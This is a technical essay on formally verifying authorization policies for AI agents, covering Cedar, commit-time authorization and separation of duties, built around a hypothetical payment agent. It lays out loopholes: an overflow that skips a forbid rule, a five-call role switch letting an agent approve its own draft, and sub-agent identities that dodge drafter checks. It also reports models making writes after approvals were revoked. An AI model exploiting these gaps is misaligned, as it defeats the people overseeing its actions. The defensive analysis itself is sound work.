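If a request has an amount of 100 and a fee of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest integer Cedar can represent, the addition overflows. Cedar then skips the forbid rule, and the permit rule allows the payment. Such a request is more plausible from an agent than from a person filling in a form, because a language model generates the arguments of the agent's tool calls.

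Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports that Cedar failed a test that required validation to catch overflows and missing entities. The security firm Doyensec built the tests with funding from Teleport, which has its own engine in the comparison. This was the only Cedar failure that Doyensec observed, and the other three in the results are predictions.

A solver can find the overflow because Cedar's translation represents errors explicitly and treats a failed forbid rule as one that does not match. Moving the condition into the permit rule fixes the problem, since an error there leads to denial. Separate forbid rules are still a good way to protect important prohibitions from later edits, but their conditions should be simple enough that they can't fail. The payment agent's forbid rule only tests for a role, so it does not have this problem as long as the data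 is complete.

### Checking the analysis itself

In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved their translation correct only on paper. Besides translation, an analysis has to combine the permit and forbid rules, add the laws of the hierarchy, call the solver and turn its answer into a concrete request. A mistake in any of these steps could produce a false proof. Torlak presents SymCert, a Lean framework with machine-checked proofs for every step except the solver itself.

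The proof that the translation is correct combines two facts. If the translator receives concrete values instead of unknowns, it returns the same answer as the Cedar evaluator. Torlak calls this reducibility. The other fact, interpretability, is that filling in the unknowns after translation gives the same result as filling them in before. Together they connect the formula to the real decision:

```
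fill(translate(rule, unknowns), values)
   =  translate(rule, fill(unknowns, values))     by interpretability
   =  evaluate(rule, concrete request)            by reducibility
```

Given both facts, the final Lean proof takes four lines. An earlier attempt to prove correctness directly in another language took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. SymCert's proofs still total almost 22,000 lines, compared with about 2,200 for the programs they describe.

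SymCert also settles the completeness question that the footprint left open. In one of Torlak's examples, about an online course platform, the solver returns a hierarchy in which a category called "All" is its own ancestor. No law excluded this cycle because the category lies outside the footprint. SymCert keeps the solver's choices for entities in the footprint and removes all ancestors from the others. Evaluating the rules never involves those other entities, so the decision doesn't change, and the result is a valid request with valid data. Torlak proves that this repair always works.

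Five analyses in an internal AWS service use the framework. They check whether a policy denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies never allow the same request. Writing all five and proving them sound and complete took one working day.

These proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data contains every entity that the rules and the request mention. The monitor supplies the data, so it has to meet the second assumption. The AWS service runs a Rust version of the analyses, which its developers test daily against the Lean version, so customers again rely on testing to show that the two versions agree.

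### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues timed the analysis on three example applications, for document sharing, code hosting and to-do lists. They replaced each rule that listed several actions with a separate rule for each action, then used the solver to check whether the permissions had changed. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

They repeated the test with a deliberate error. In Cedar, `action in [...]` also covers any action that the schema places below a listed one, whereas `==` does not. Adding such an action to the schema means the old and new rules are no longer equivalent, even though nobody has edited either. The solver detected this in all three applications, with median times between about 55 and 134 milliseconds. A proof about a Cedar policy therefore holds for one schema, and a schema change is a reason to rerun it.

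Torlak later measured SymCert on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers. In each application, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found redundant or overlapping rules in three of the eight. These policies have at most 15 rules each, so the times are weak evidence of how long queries would take for an organisation with thousands of rules.

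Cutler and colleagues also compared how quickly Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego decide a single request. OpenFGA is a system that derives permissions from recorded relationships, such as who owns a document. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general tool for automated decisions. By median time, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego.

Cedar's designers ran this comparison, and the set-up favoured Cedar in some respects. They used OpenFGA's in-memory storage, which its developers intend mainly for debugging and have not optimised. All three applications use nested groups, which Cedar handles directly but Rego must compute within the policy. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes group membership beforehand. In the largest document-sharing test, the median time was 5 microseconds for Cedar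 and 676 for Rego. This difference hardly matters for an agent, because a language model takes far longer than either to choose its next tool call.

### An edit that looks stricter

The practical value of complete analysis is clearest in small edits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that applies bulk discounts. The original rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition to the exception, which then reads "unless the order includes limited-edition products and exceeds 200 items".

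An extra condition looks like an extra restriction. But it restricts the exception, and a narrower exception makes the permission wider. In the notation of the earlier examples:

```
old:   quantity >= 50  and not limited
new:   quantity >= 50  and not (limited and quantity > 200)

new and not old:   limited  and  quantity >= 50  and  quantity <= 200
old and not new:   impossible
```

The new rule allows limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, all of which the old rule blocked. AWS gives an order of 73 items as an example. The comparison tool finds no discount request that the old policy allows and the new one blocks, so it labels the new policy "more permissive" for discounts. It also confirms that the policy's refund permissions have not changed.

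An edit can also remove access by mistake. In AWS's example of a photo-sharing application, one rule lets users see their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into a permit rule for owners, a permit rule for images and a forbid rule for private files. The new version is easier to read, but it stops owners from seeing their own private photos because the forbid rule overrides the permit rule for owners. The comparison reports the new version as "less permissive".

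### Which checks AgentCore runs

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its gateway sits between agents and their remote tools and blocks every tool call that no policy permits. Administrators can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in plain language for a language model to draft.

AgentCore first builds a schema from the descriptions of the available tools, and the validator checks that the policy refers only to tools and parameters that exist. Cedar Analysis, the toolkit built on Cedar's translation, then checks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one AWS example, a refund rule requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". In another, a rule grants a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order.

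When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines them all together. It would find, for example, that a rule permitting refunds under $100 for Gold customers has no effect because another rule forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. If it finds such an error, AgentCore rejects the operation and returns an explanation.

All of these checks detect signs of a mistake without a specification of what the owner wants. Applied to the payment agent, they would probably flag the rule that always permits dropping a role, although it is intentional. They would not flag the deletion of the forbid rule on approvals, since the remaining rules contain no contradiction. Catching that deletion requires checking invariant (A) directly or comparing the policy with its previous version, which an open-source command-line tool from AWS can do.

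### What Rego and XACML gain and lose

Rego can express much more than Cedar. It extends Datalog, a logic language with recursive rules, so policy writers can follow chains of relationships, search data in complex ways and define their own methods for combining permissions. Its policies can also return structured data instead of a plain allow or deny. However, no procedure can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so no tool can fully compare policies across all of Rego. Cutler and colleagues add that Rego has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny", which makes one team's policies harder for another to understand.

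Some policies can be fully analysed even when their language as a whole cannot. For example, a team could restrict itself to simple Rego rules without recursion and translate those for a solver. It would give up much the same features as Cedar's users do, but would have no validator to enforce the restriction and no proofs that the translation is correct.

XACML lies somewhere in between. It supports attributes and deny rules, and its text search and matching operations are somewhat more general than Cedar's. Several research groups have built analysers for it, but each covers only part of the language. Margrave's results are sound within its subset. A later tool covers a different subset, and Cutler and colleagues describe it as neither sound nor complete. An XACML author who uses a feature outside the subset loses the analysis, and the rule affected may be the one that most needs it.

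OpenFGA shows that a language can be restricted without being analysable in practice. It has no general attributes and expresses permissions only through relationships. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues knew of no deep analysis for this family of systems, but they thought solvers for relations might make one possible.

Teleport's tests are broadly consistent with this. Rego failed many of them, often because of runtime errors or built-in functions with side effects. The results do not support a ranking of the languages, because some are predictions and others may be noise. Rego failed a scaling test with 1,000 sets but passed with 10,000 and 100,000, which looks more like noise than a property of the language. Teleport also advises against using the results to rank the languages.

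### Why OpenShell chose Cedar

NVIDIA faced this choice with its OpenShell runtime in 2026. *OpenShell* describes how the runtime sends every action through policy enforcement outside the agent's own environment. In September, Watson showed how to encode OpenShell's entire policy as logic for the solver Z3. Two months later, Raman announced OpenShell's move to Cedar and showed the same network policy in Cedar and in YAML, a general format for configuration files.

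Raman chose Cedar for its decidable comparison, and also because it is an open industry standard and offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules that refer to an agent's earlier actions. The choice makes sense for a small team, because Cedar comes with an encoding that has been proved correct. A team that wrote its own encoding would have to update it whenever the policy format changed, and would have no proof that it was correct. Cedar itself is stateless, so it keeps no record of the earlier actions that temporal policies refer to.

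### The objection that real rules need more

Cedar is arguably easy to analyse because it avoids the difficult rules. Teleport describes it as safe and deterministic but less flexible for complex rules outside typical access control. For example, a finance department might want to cap an agent's approvals at $20,000 a day and keep every line of an invoice below $1,000. Cedar cannot by itself keep the running total that the first rule requires or search through the invoice lines for the second.

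Cedar's designers reply that the missing features are themselves harmful. They left out regular expressions because, they say, these work against the language's safety goals. Doyensec's test supports this. It allowed 50 milliseconds for a rule with a regular expression, and Rego, OpenFGA and Teleport's engine all failed. Cutler and colleagues also argue that Cedar covers the common cases. They reproduced two of OpenFGA's published examples, with one simplification, and translated a sample of Amazon's cloud policies by hand. These are ordinary applications, and none involves an agent that changes roles.

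The language can still gain new features without weakening the analysis, provided that they fit the solver's decidable theories. Its developers have since added dates, durations and tags, and Torlak reports that extending SymCert's proofs took eight days for dates and durations and four for tags.

For the remaining rules, the application can compute the difficult part and pass the result to Cedar as an attribute. The daily cap then becomes a simple condition:

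```
permit approve  when approved_today + amount <= 20000
```

This moves part of the authorization logic out of the policy. Cutler and colleagues point out the same drawback of computing group membership in advance, which made Rego faster. A solver can prove that the rule never allows an approval that would take the recorded total above $20,000, but not that the application records the total correctly. If two approvals arrive at the same moment, both might be checked against the old figure.

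## Why does a proof about every request not settle the matter when roles change?

In one important respect, a solver's proof still holds when roles change. When Cedar's analysis finds no violation of an invariant, it has searched over stored data as well as requests. Disselkoen and colleagues describe it as searching for a request together with an "entity store", which holds the attributes and role memberships. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies and a solver checks them. Every claim the solver certifies covers all the requests that a schema allows, a set the paper calls the "request universe".

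A role change only adds or removes a link in the stored data, and the search covered the data both with and without that link. Invariant (A), that no approval is allowed while the caller holds Preparer, therefore remains true after any number of role changes in any order, and nobody has to rerun the proof.

The proof covers one request at a time and assumes that the data used to judge it is correct at that moment. It cannot relate an approval to a draft the same agent wrote an hour earlier. It also does not cover the interval between the monitor's decision and the payment, when the data can change.

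### Five permitted steps that break invariant (C)

Invariant (C) requires that no agent approves a payment it drafted. Suppose agent 7 starts with only Reader and makes these calls:

```
call                      roles afterwards      why the monitor allows it
1  take Preparer          Reader, Preparer      does not hold Approver
2  draft payment 1042     Reader, Preparer      holds Preparer
3  drop Preparer          Reader                always permitted
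4  take Approver          Reader, Approver      does not hold Preparer
5  approve payment 1042   Reader, Approver      holds Approver, not Preparer
```

The monitor evaluates every rule correctly. (A) holds because the agent no longer has Preparer when it approves. (B) holds throughout this run because the two roles never overlap, but proving it for every run requires searching over role combinations. (C) fails at the fifth call.

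The monitor has too little data for any rewording of the approval rule to fix this. If a colleague had drafted payment 1042 and agent 7 had made the same role changes, the fifth call would be legitimate, yet it would have the same principal, roles, action and payment as the one above. A rule that uses only those facts must allow both calls or deny both.

The problem is older than AI agents. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes an employee, Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. His employer then revokes that permission and gives him permission to authorize payments, so Bob can pay for his own order although he never had both permissions at once. A human employee has to transfer to another job to change roles this way, while the payment agent can do it in three tool calls.

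One remedy Li and colleagues suggest is to clear a user's unfinished work before revoking a permission. The payment agent could then drop the Preparer role only when none of its drafts was awaiting approval. That would prevent the sequence, but the agent would have to remain a Preparer until someone else had dealt with every draft.

### Kinds of separation of duties

"Separation of duties" is a name for several different rules. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, collect five, which would treat the payment agent as follows:

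| Kind | What it forbids | Effect on the five calls |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One user ever acting in both roles | Blocks call 4 |
| Simple dynamic | One user having both roles active at once | None |
| Object-based | Acting on an object the user has already acted on | Blocks call 5 |
| Operational | One user's roles together covering every action in a task | Blocks call 4 if the task is "draft and approve" |
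| History-based | One user performing every action of a task on the same object | Blocks call 5 if the task is "draft and approve" |

Invariant (B) is simple dynamic separation. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't enforce separation of duties at all, since a user can finish one session, start another with the other role and complete the task alone. In their view, it serves least privilege by limiting what a user can do at any one moment. The American standard for RBAC calls this rule "dynamic separation of duty", while other authors, including Li and colleagues, use that term for rules that depend on a history. An owner who buys a product with "dynamic separation of duty" may therefore get (B) and believe it is (C).

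Static separation, which bars anyone from ever holding two conflicting roles, works only if it counts roles held in the past. In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues describe a bank teller who is promoted to auditor before the annual audit. The standard rule compares only the roles that someone has at the same time, so it lets the new auditor check cash that she handled herself. Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. That objection is weaker for software agents, because a company can start a second agent far more easily than it can hire a second clerk.

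Static separation has its own verification problem. It aims to prevent any single user from having every permission needed for a sensitive task, usually through a list of role pairs that no user may combine. Li and colleagues point out that the list may not achieve this goal. If one role contains all the permissions, for instance, no exclusion between roles can help. They prove that checking a list against the goal is coNP-complete even in the simplest case, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. However, the check translates directly into a satisfiability problem, which solvers often handle well in practice.

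Some tasks need restrictions that rules about roles cannot express. In Chadwick and colleagues' tax refund example, one clerk prepares a cheque, two managers decide on it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. The two clerks must be different people, even though they have the same role. An administrator could create a separate role for each step, but Chadwick and colleagues instead keep a history of earlier decisions and attach it to a "business context", such as one refund or one audit period. The context also determines when the system can delete the history. Without such a limit, a monitor for a long-running agent would have to keep every record forever.

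### The Chinese Wall

The classic history-based rule comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models the obligations of a market analyst who advises several companies and must not use inside knowledge of one to advise its competitor. The model groups each company's files into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class.

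A new analyst may open any dataset. Once he has opened Oil Company A's, he may still open Bank A's but no longer Oil Company B's. If he had opened Oil Company B's first, the system would have blocked Oil Company A's instead. To apply this rule, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks every file that a user has opened:

```
allow opening a file when, for every file this user has already opened,
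      the two files concern the same company
   or the two companies are in different conflict-of-interest classes
```

The analyst's permissions change because of what he has already accessed, even though his role and the text of the rule stay the same. Brewer and Nash prove that, if the table starts empty, no user can ever open the datasets of two competitors. The proof relies on the table being updated with each access, so it covers sequences of requests, unlike the solver queries described so far.

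They also show why fixed labels can't replace the table. The Bell-LaPadula model decides access by comparing a user's clearance with a file's classification. An administrator could use it to imitate the Chinese Wall by assigning each analyst one company's dataset per class in advance, which gives 27 possible combinations for three classes of three companies. But if a colleague falls ill, a manager may want to move an analyst to a different company in the same class. That is safe only if the analyst has never opened the old company's files, and the labels don't record whether he has. The payment agent's roles likewise don't record what the agent has drafted.

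A history rule can also leave some work that nobody is allowed to do. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict-of-interest class. Payments need at least two principals, because a single agent that obeys (C) can never get its own drafts approved.

### Recording who drafted each payment

The payment agent doesn't need a full table of past actions. It is enough for each payment to carry the identity of its drafter, which a rule can then test:

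```
forbid approve  when payment.drafted_by == principal
```

The monitor now denies the fifth call, but the agent can still approve payments that others drafted. Because the relevant history is now an ordinary attribute, a solver can analyse the rule as before.

As in the proof of (A), the forbid rule contradicts the formula for a violation, so the solver proves that the policy never lets a caller approve a payment whose recorded drafter is that caller. Invariant (C) concerns the actual drafter, so the owner also has to assume that the payment system writes the caller's identity on every draft and that nobody can alter it afterwards. Cedar's rules only read data, so the Cedar analysis can't check this assumption, which becomes part of the trusted base.

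The record also has to match what the owner means by "drafted". If agent 9 starts a payment and agent 7 later changes the amount and the bank account, agent 7 should arguably not approve it. The policy would cover this case if the record held the set of everyone who has edited the payment and the rule tested whether the caller is in that set.

Missing data is also a risk because Cedar skips a forbid rule that causes an error. A payment imported from an older system might have no `drafted_by` attribute, so the rule would not block its approval. Making the attribute required in the schema helps if the monitor also rejects data that doesn't fit the schema. For added protection, the permit rule can require that a drafter is recorded and differs from the caller.

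Other conditions on the past are harder to reduce to one stored fact. Rules that refer directly to earlier actions need temporal conditions, which create their own verification problems.

### When the same agent has a new identity

The repaired rule compares two identities, so its effectiveness depends on how the system assigns them. Suppose agent 7 drafts payment 1042, starts a sub-agent called 7b and gives it Approver. The recorded drafter is agent 7 and the caller is 7b, so the monitor allows the approval. The same thing happens if the platform gives an agent a new identity for each session. In both cases the solver's proof is still correct, because the drafter and the approver are different principals.

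Brewer and Nash anticipated this and insisted that the history belong to the human user, because keeping a separate history for each combination of user and process would let someone open two competitors' files by using two programs. Simon and Zurko likewise required that an administrator be able to group all of a user's principals, so that duties are separate between users, "not just principals".

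For agents, the rule could compare the parties on whose behalf the two principals act:

```
forbid approve  when payment.drafted_for == principal.acts_for
```

If agent 7 and its sub-agent both act for the same analyst, neither can approve the other's drafts. But it is hard to choose which party `acts_for` should name. If every agent in a company ultimately acts for the finance department, the rule blocks all approvals. If `acts_for` means the agent that started the current one, a sub-agent's own sub-agent may escape the rule. A solver can't settle this, so the owner has to decide whose independent judgement the approval is supposed to provide.

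Some agent runtimes at least control who can grant permissions. *L3M* (2026) presents a runtime in which an agent can grant permissions to its children but never to itself. Developers can, but need not, split a task between two agents so that the one that builds a program cannot run it. A ban on self-granted permissions would not by itself make a child independent of the parent that instructs it.

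Identity is even harder to establish when agents work across organisations. Chadwick and colleagues describe partnerships in which several authorities assign roles and no single system knows all the roles a user has. A user can then present one role today and a conflicting one tomorrow. A monitor can detect this from its history only if both requests carry identities that it can match.

### A role withdrawn after the check

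Storing the drafter's identity solves the problem of event order, but not the problem of timing. Suppose agent 7 legitimately holds the Approver role and asks to approve a colleague's draft. The monitor allows the call, but before the payment service acts on it, an administrator withdraws the role because the agent has been behaving oddly. The payment still goes through, like the queued trade in Shajari's example. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

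The example has so far assumed that the monitor always has the current roles. In a large system this is difficult to achieve, because the authorization data exists in many copies. Google's Zanzibar, which decides who may see files, photos and videos across the company's services, is the best-documented case. According to Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, in *Zanzibar*, it stores more than two trillion access control lists, replicates them in tens of data centres and answers millions of checks a second. A server that used an old copy of a list could cause what they call the "new enemy" problem:

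1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document.
2. She asks Charlie to add new material to the document.
3. Bob opens the document, a server checks him against the old list, and he sees the new material.

In another version, Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it. If a server applies the two changes in the wrong order, Bob can read documents that were never meant for him.

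Checking the latest data worldwide on every request would prevent both problems, but it would be slow and would fail whenever distant data centres lost contact. Zanzibar instead timestamps changes so that no change gets an earlier timestamp than one it depends on. When Charlie saves his material, the document service gets a token from Zanzibar, called a zookie, that encodes the current time, and stores it with the new version. Every later check on that version includes the zookie, and Zanzibar must use data at least as recent as the time it encodes. Since Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved, that data reflects the removal.

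Zanzibar does not guarantee that revocation takes effect at once. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document, a check may still use slightly older data and let him in. This is a reasonable compromise for a document that Bob could have read a minute earlier, but a poor one for payments, where the harm comes from the next action. Zanzibar uses the latest data to check whether somebody may change content. However, Pang and colleagues say that this check need not happen in the same transaction as the change, so somebody could still lose their role between the two.

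### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes to close that last gap for AI agents. His requirement, commit-time authorization, is that a complete and current justification covers the exact effect at the moment when the effect becomes permanent. A justification has up to five parts:

- A live grant, such as an approval that nobody has withdrawn.
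- Current premises, which are the facts the approval relied on, such as the version of the payment record.
- Completed dependencies, such as an earlier step that had to finish first.
- A binding to the exact effect, so that approval of payment 1042 cannot release payment 1043.
- Eligibility of the path, meaning for instance that nobody has cancelled this branch of the work.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. In his example, approval 3 was given for version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moved to version 8, and somebody granted approval 4 for that version but later revoked it. Approval 3 is still live and approval 4 names the current version, so a program that checks the two conditions separately finds both satisfied. Yet no live approval covers version 8. The mistake lies in the order of the quantifiers:

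```
unsafe:     for every condition, some justification meets it
required:   some justification meets every condition
```

The service that carries out the effect must make this check and write the effect in one indivisible operation, so that nothing can change in between. This is straightforward when one database holds both the approvals and the payments. If they belong to different services, the approval service issues a reservation that is valid for one exact effect, works once and soon expires. The reservation can still be used after the approval ends, but only until it expires.

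Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every effect in a sequence has a valid justification when it is written, even if approvals disappear and versions change between steps. The proof assumes that all effects pass through the protected service, that the check and the write happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. He also proved counterexamples that show why these assumptions are necessary. For instance, an unauthorized effect can occur if the service acts on an earlier check after a revocation.

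### What agents do when an approval disappears

To see whether agents notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change on a local service. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner of the relevant fact withdrew the approval or changed another condition. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many of 36 runs finished the task with an unauthorized effect when the service made no check of its own:

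| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

The "no signal" column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in many of those runs they could not discover the change, so finishing the task was bound to be unauthorized. A fairer test is the 14 changes that the agents could have found with their ordinary reading tools. Even in those cases, GPT finished with an unauthorized effect in 8, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped mainly when a model used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

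Notices worked well for the three stronger models, but they have to arrive in time. Qwen often sent the final write together with the preparatory call, before any notice could reach it. In a test with LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, a script acting as the approver approved a pending call after the facts had changed, and LangChain ran the call without checking again. The model had no turn in between, so it could not have prevented this. All 28 writes in that test went through without authority, while a protected version of the same service refused all 28.

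Tests that score only the final result miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and revoked the customer's authorization just before the first change to the account. With each of Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the agent made the unauthorized change in all three runs and received full marks.

He also had the models fix bugs with OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. After the agent had read its permission to publish the fix to production, he revoked that permission. When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet together published all 12 fixes despite the revocation. When it also checked the permission while publishing, no fix reached production, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a separately authorized test environment instead. The release instructions named that alternative,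 so the result doesn't show that agents would find an authorized option on their own.

### How much the check at commit achieves

A second check shortly before an action takes effect is not enough. Across three test systems, Santos-Grueiro tried 12 unauthorized actions against each defence. An unguarded service carried out all 12, and one that rechecked the state of the resource just before writing still carried out 9. Services that checked the full justification as part of the write blocked all 12, with or without CommitGate, his program for selecting a justification. Making the check and the write one indivisible step therefore prevents the unauthorized actions, while CommitGate mostly saves developers from writing new selection logic for each service.

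CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Contention is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first write had changed the record version specified in their approvals. A single agent can also cause this conflict. All five models sent two approved writes to the same ticket in one message, and the first write invalidated the approval for the second.

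The experiments don't show how often such failures occur in practice, because the 18 tasks are synthetic and each ran once per condition. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories describing real cases in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the approval didn't cover what the product executed. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw alone. Shu, who built a competing system, reimplemented the approach and measured 44.5% invalid commits on a set of attacks, although Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and protected service.

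Commit-time authorization would not stop the five-step sequence by itself, because agent 7 currently holds Approver at the fifth call. The policy must also check who drafted the payment. Conversely, the repaired rule protects the payment only if the service reads the caller's roles when it commits the write. The payment agent therefore needs both measures. They are compatible, since Cedar reproduced all 30 of the synthetic decisions on which Santos-Grueiro tested it. A team could therefore analyse the conditions with a solver, as long as the surrounding program fetches the facts and enforces the answer at commit time.

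### When the user changes the instructions

Users also change their minds during a task, usually about only part of it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is booking flights for two passengers when the user moves passenger B to another date. Keeping all the earlier permissions would be unsafe, because the user never agreed to the new flight or its price. But if the agent discarded them all, it would have to ask again about passenger A, for whom nothing has changed.

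Their framework stores permissions in a graph. Some nodes record what the user has authorized, such as a price limit of $100. Others record facts from a trusted source, such as a fare of $80, or values calculated from both, such as the payment. An edge means that one node depends on another. When a node changes, the framework invalidates and recalculates only the nodes that depend on it. If the fare rises to $120, the recalculated payment is current but no longer authorized, because it exceeds the limit. The framework then prompts the user to raise the limit for passenger B and keeps passenger A's permissions.

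Some consequences need separate consent. If the user pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, the framework asks about the $152 loss even though the user already approved the booking. When several things are missing, it requests only those it cannot work out from the others. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the smallest set of requests that covers everything missing, given the declared dependencies. If an action would break a business rule that the user has no power to waive, the framework refuses instead of asking.

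They tested the framework on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with three models and simulated customers. Without protection, 75 of the 492 runs included an unsafe change, compared with 8 under the framework. The framework also had the highest rate of safely completed tasks in five of the six combinations of model and domain. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on retail tasks, where the unprotected agent did slightly better. Two instances of a language model judged which actions were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements.

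A second test replayed recorded actions after one or more changes to permissions or facts, using fixed rules in place of a live model. It allowed each method up to four answers from the user or another source:

| Method | Cases completed safely | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approvals | 25.0% | 702 |
| Discard all approvals after a change | 37.5% | 0 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 91.7% | 0 |

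Discarding everything was just as safe, but it used up the permitted answers on questions the user had already settled. Wang and colleagues designed this test around the kind of change their method handles, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from the size of the gap.

The payment agent could use the same idea. If the owner lowers the limit from $5,000 to $3,000 halfway through a batch, the approvals of larger payments lapse and the rest remain valid. This works only if somebody has declared every dependency correctly. If the graph has no edge from the limit to an approval, that approval remains valid after the change. The proof of minimal requests doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the graph is correct. The framework also rechecks versions before it sends a call, not inside the service's own write, so a check at commit is still needed in case the limit changes in the last few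 milliseconds.

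## Can one work out in advance which roles an agent could ever reach?

To prove invariant (B), that no agent ever holds Preparer and Approver together, the analyst has to show that the rules for taking and dropping roles never produce that combination.

This is a reachability problem. Given a principal's starting roles and the rules for granting and removing roles, does any permitted sequence of changes lead to a particular combination of roles? A sequence counts even if no agent is likely to follow it, so the analyst doesn't have to predict what a language model will do.

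### Listing the payment agent's role sets

With three roles, there are eight possible role sets. The payment agent starts with only Reader, and the rules give it these choices:

```
roles held             permitted role changes
Reader                 take Preparer, take Approver
Reader, Preparer       drop Preparer
Reader, Approver       drop Approver
```

Every permitted change leads to a set that is already on the list, so the list is complete. The agent can reach three of the eight sets. Of the other five, four lack Reader and the fifth contains all three roles. None of the reachable sets contains both Preparer and Approver, which proves (B). If somebody deleted the forbid rule on approvals, the proof of (A) would need an assumption that this result justifies.

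The proof assumes that roles change one at a time. If the monitor checked requests for both roles before recording either change, it would grant both. The proof also assumes that nobody changes roles by another route, such as editing the database directly.

Listing the role sets works for three roles, but each additional role doubles the number of sets. Thirty independent roles give 2^30 sets, or about 1.07 billion. A computer could still list those, but 60 roles give more than a billion billion. Adding agents also increases the number of sets. Ten payment agents with three roles each have 2^30 combined role sets, although only 3^10, or 59,049, are reachable. For (B), the analyst can ignore nine of the ten agents, because each agent's rules test only its own roles. This no longer works when agents can grant roles to each other.

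### When no procedure can answer the question

The general question is older than roles. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects also have columns, so a subject can have rights over another subject or itself.

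Commands change the matrix. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. It has no loops. One of the payment agent's rules could look like this:

```
command take_Approver(agent)
  if    not_preparer in (agent, agent)
  then  enter approver into (agent, agent)
        delete not_approver from (agent, agent)
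```

Since a command can't test whether a right is absent, this version records "does not hold Preparer" as a right of its own.

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell of the access matrix that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved, by simulating a Turing machine in the matrix, that no procedure can answer this correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

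A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of internal states. No procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter its final state. The proof represents the machine in the matrix as follows:

- Each tape cell is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
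- The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's internal state is another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.
- A right called `end` marks the last subject.

Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the head is on the second cell in state q. The machine's instructions are to replace X with Y, switch to state p and move left. One command makes the change:

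```
before:   s1: W        s2: X, q     s3: Y     s4: Z, end
after:    s1: W, p     s2: Y        s3: Y     s4: Z, end
```

The command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights X and q. When the head moves right beyond the last cell, another command creates a new subject, gives it the blank symbol and moves `end` to it. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can do that.

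The proof depends on creating subjects without limit. If no subjects can be created, the tape has a fixed length and there are finitely many possible matrices, so a search through them must end. Harrison and colleagues prove that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, as is comparing Amazon's policies.

Starting a sub-agent corresponds to creating a subject. If agents can start sub-agents without limit and the rules for passing rights between them are as flexible as these commands, no tool can answer every reachability question. Capping the total number of agents makes these questions decidable, though answering them may still be very slow.

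### How far the undecidability result reaches

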